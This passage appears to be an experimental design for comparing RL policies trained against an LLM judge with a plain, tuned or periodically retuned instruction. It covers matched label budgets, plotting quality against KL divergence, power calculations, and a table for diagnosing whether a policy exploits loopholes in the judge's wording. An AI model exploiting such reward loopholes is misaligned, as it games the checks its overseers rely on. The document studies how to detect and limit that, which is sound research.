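- an instruction tuned on outputs from the starting policy, then fixed
- an instruction tuned in the same way, then retuned at intervals on fresh outputs

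The second and third conditions should use the same total number of labels. If retuning uses more labels, its advantage could come from the larger sample instead of the newer outputs. Each search produces a different instruction, so the experiment should run the search several times and train at least one policy on each result. Ten policies trained on a single tuned instruction would show only whether that instruction works.

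The reward should be the two-way yes-probability in every run. Before training, the experimenters would measure the judge's calibration and how well it ranks outputs for the same prompt, using outputs that no search had used. This would show how much the tuning had improved the judge. During training, people would label outputs without knowing which condition they came from or how the judge scored them, and the retuning search must never use these labels.

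Comparing policies after the same number of steps could be misleading. A tuned judge might give weaker rewards, so that the policy changes less and has less chance to find loopholes. Suppose that after 500 steps the run with the plain instruction has a KL divergence of 40 nats from the starting policy and 60% good outputs, while the run with the tuned instruction has 15 nats and 66%. If the plain run had 67% good outputs when it passed 15 nats, the tuned run is ahead at step 500 only because its policy has changed more slowly.

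The main comparison should therefore be a plot of the share of good outputs against KL divergence. The average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ over the trained policy's outputs estimates the divergence, where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the starting one. Two policies with equal divergence can have had unequal chances to exploit the judge, as the 1% example shows, so the experiment should also compare the best checkpoint from each condition. Those checkpoints should be chosen using a separate set of labels, to avoid selection bias.

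The number of labels determines how small a difference the test can detect. If about 60% of outputs are good, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 380 labels per condition at each point of comparison. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,500. These figures leave out differences between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

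If the tuned run does worse, scoring its outputs again with the plain instruction would help explain why:

| High-scoring outputs that people label bad | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High under the tuned instruction, low under the plain one | The policy exploits something in the tuned wording |
| High under both | The policy exploits a weakness that the judge has under either wording |

The plain run's outputs also need to be scored under the tuned instruction. If many of its bad outputs score low there, tuning has closed loopholes in the plain instruction. If each run exploits only its own instruction, the less harmful instruction is the one whose run produces a larger share of good outputs.

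An overfit instruction would have better agreement before training, but its run would produce a smaller share of good outputs than the plain run at equal divergence. If retuning prevented that loss, the likely cause would be outdated training examples. If the retuned runs still did worse, the more likely problem would be the search itself, which may have had too few labels or optimized the wrong measure of agreement.
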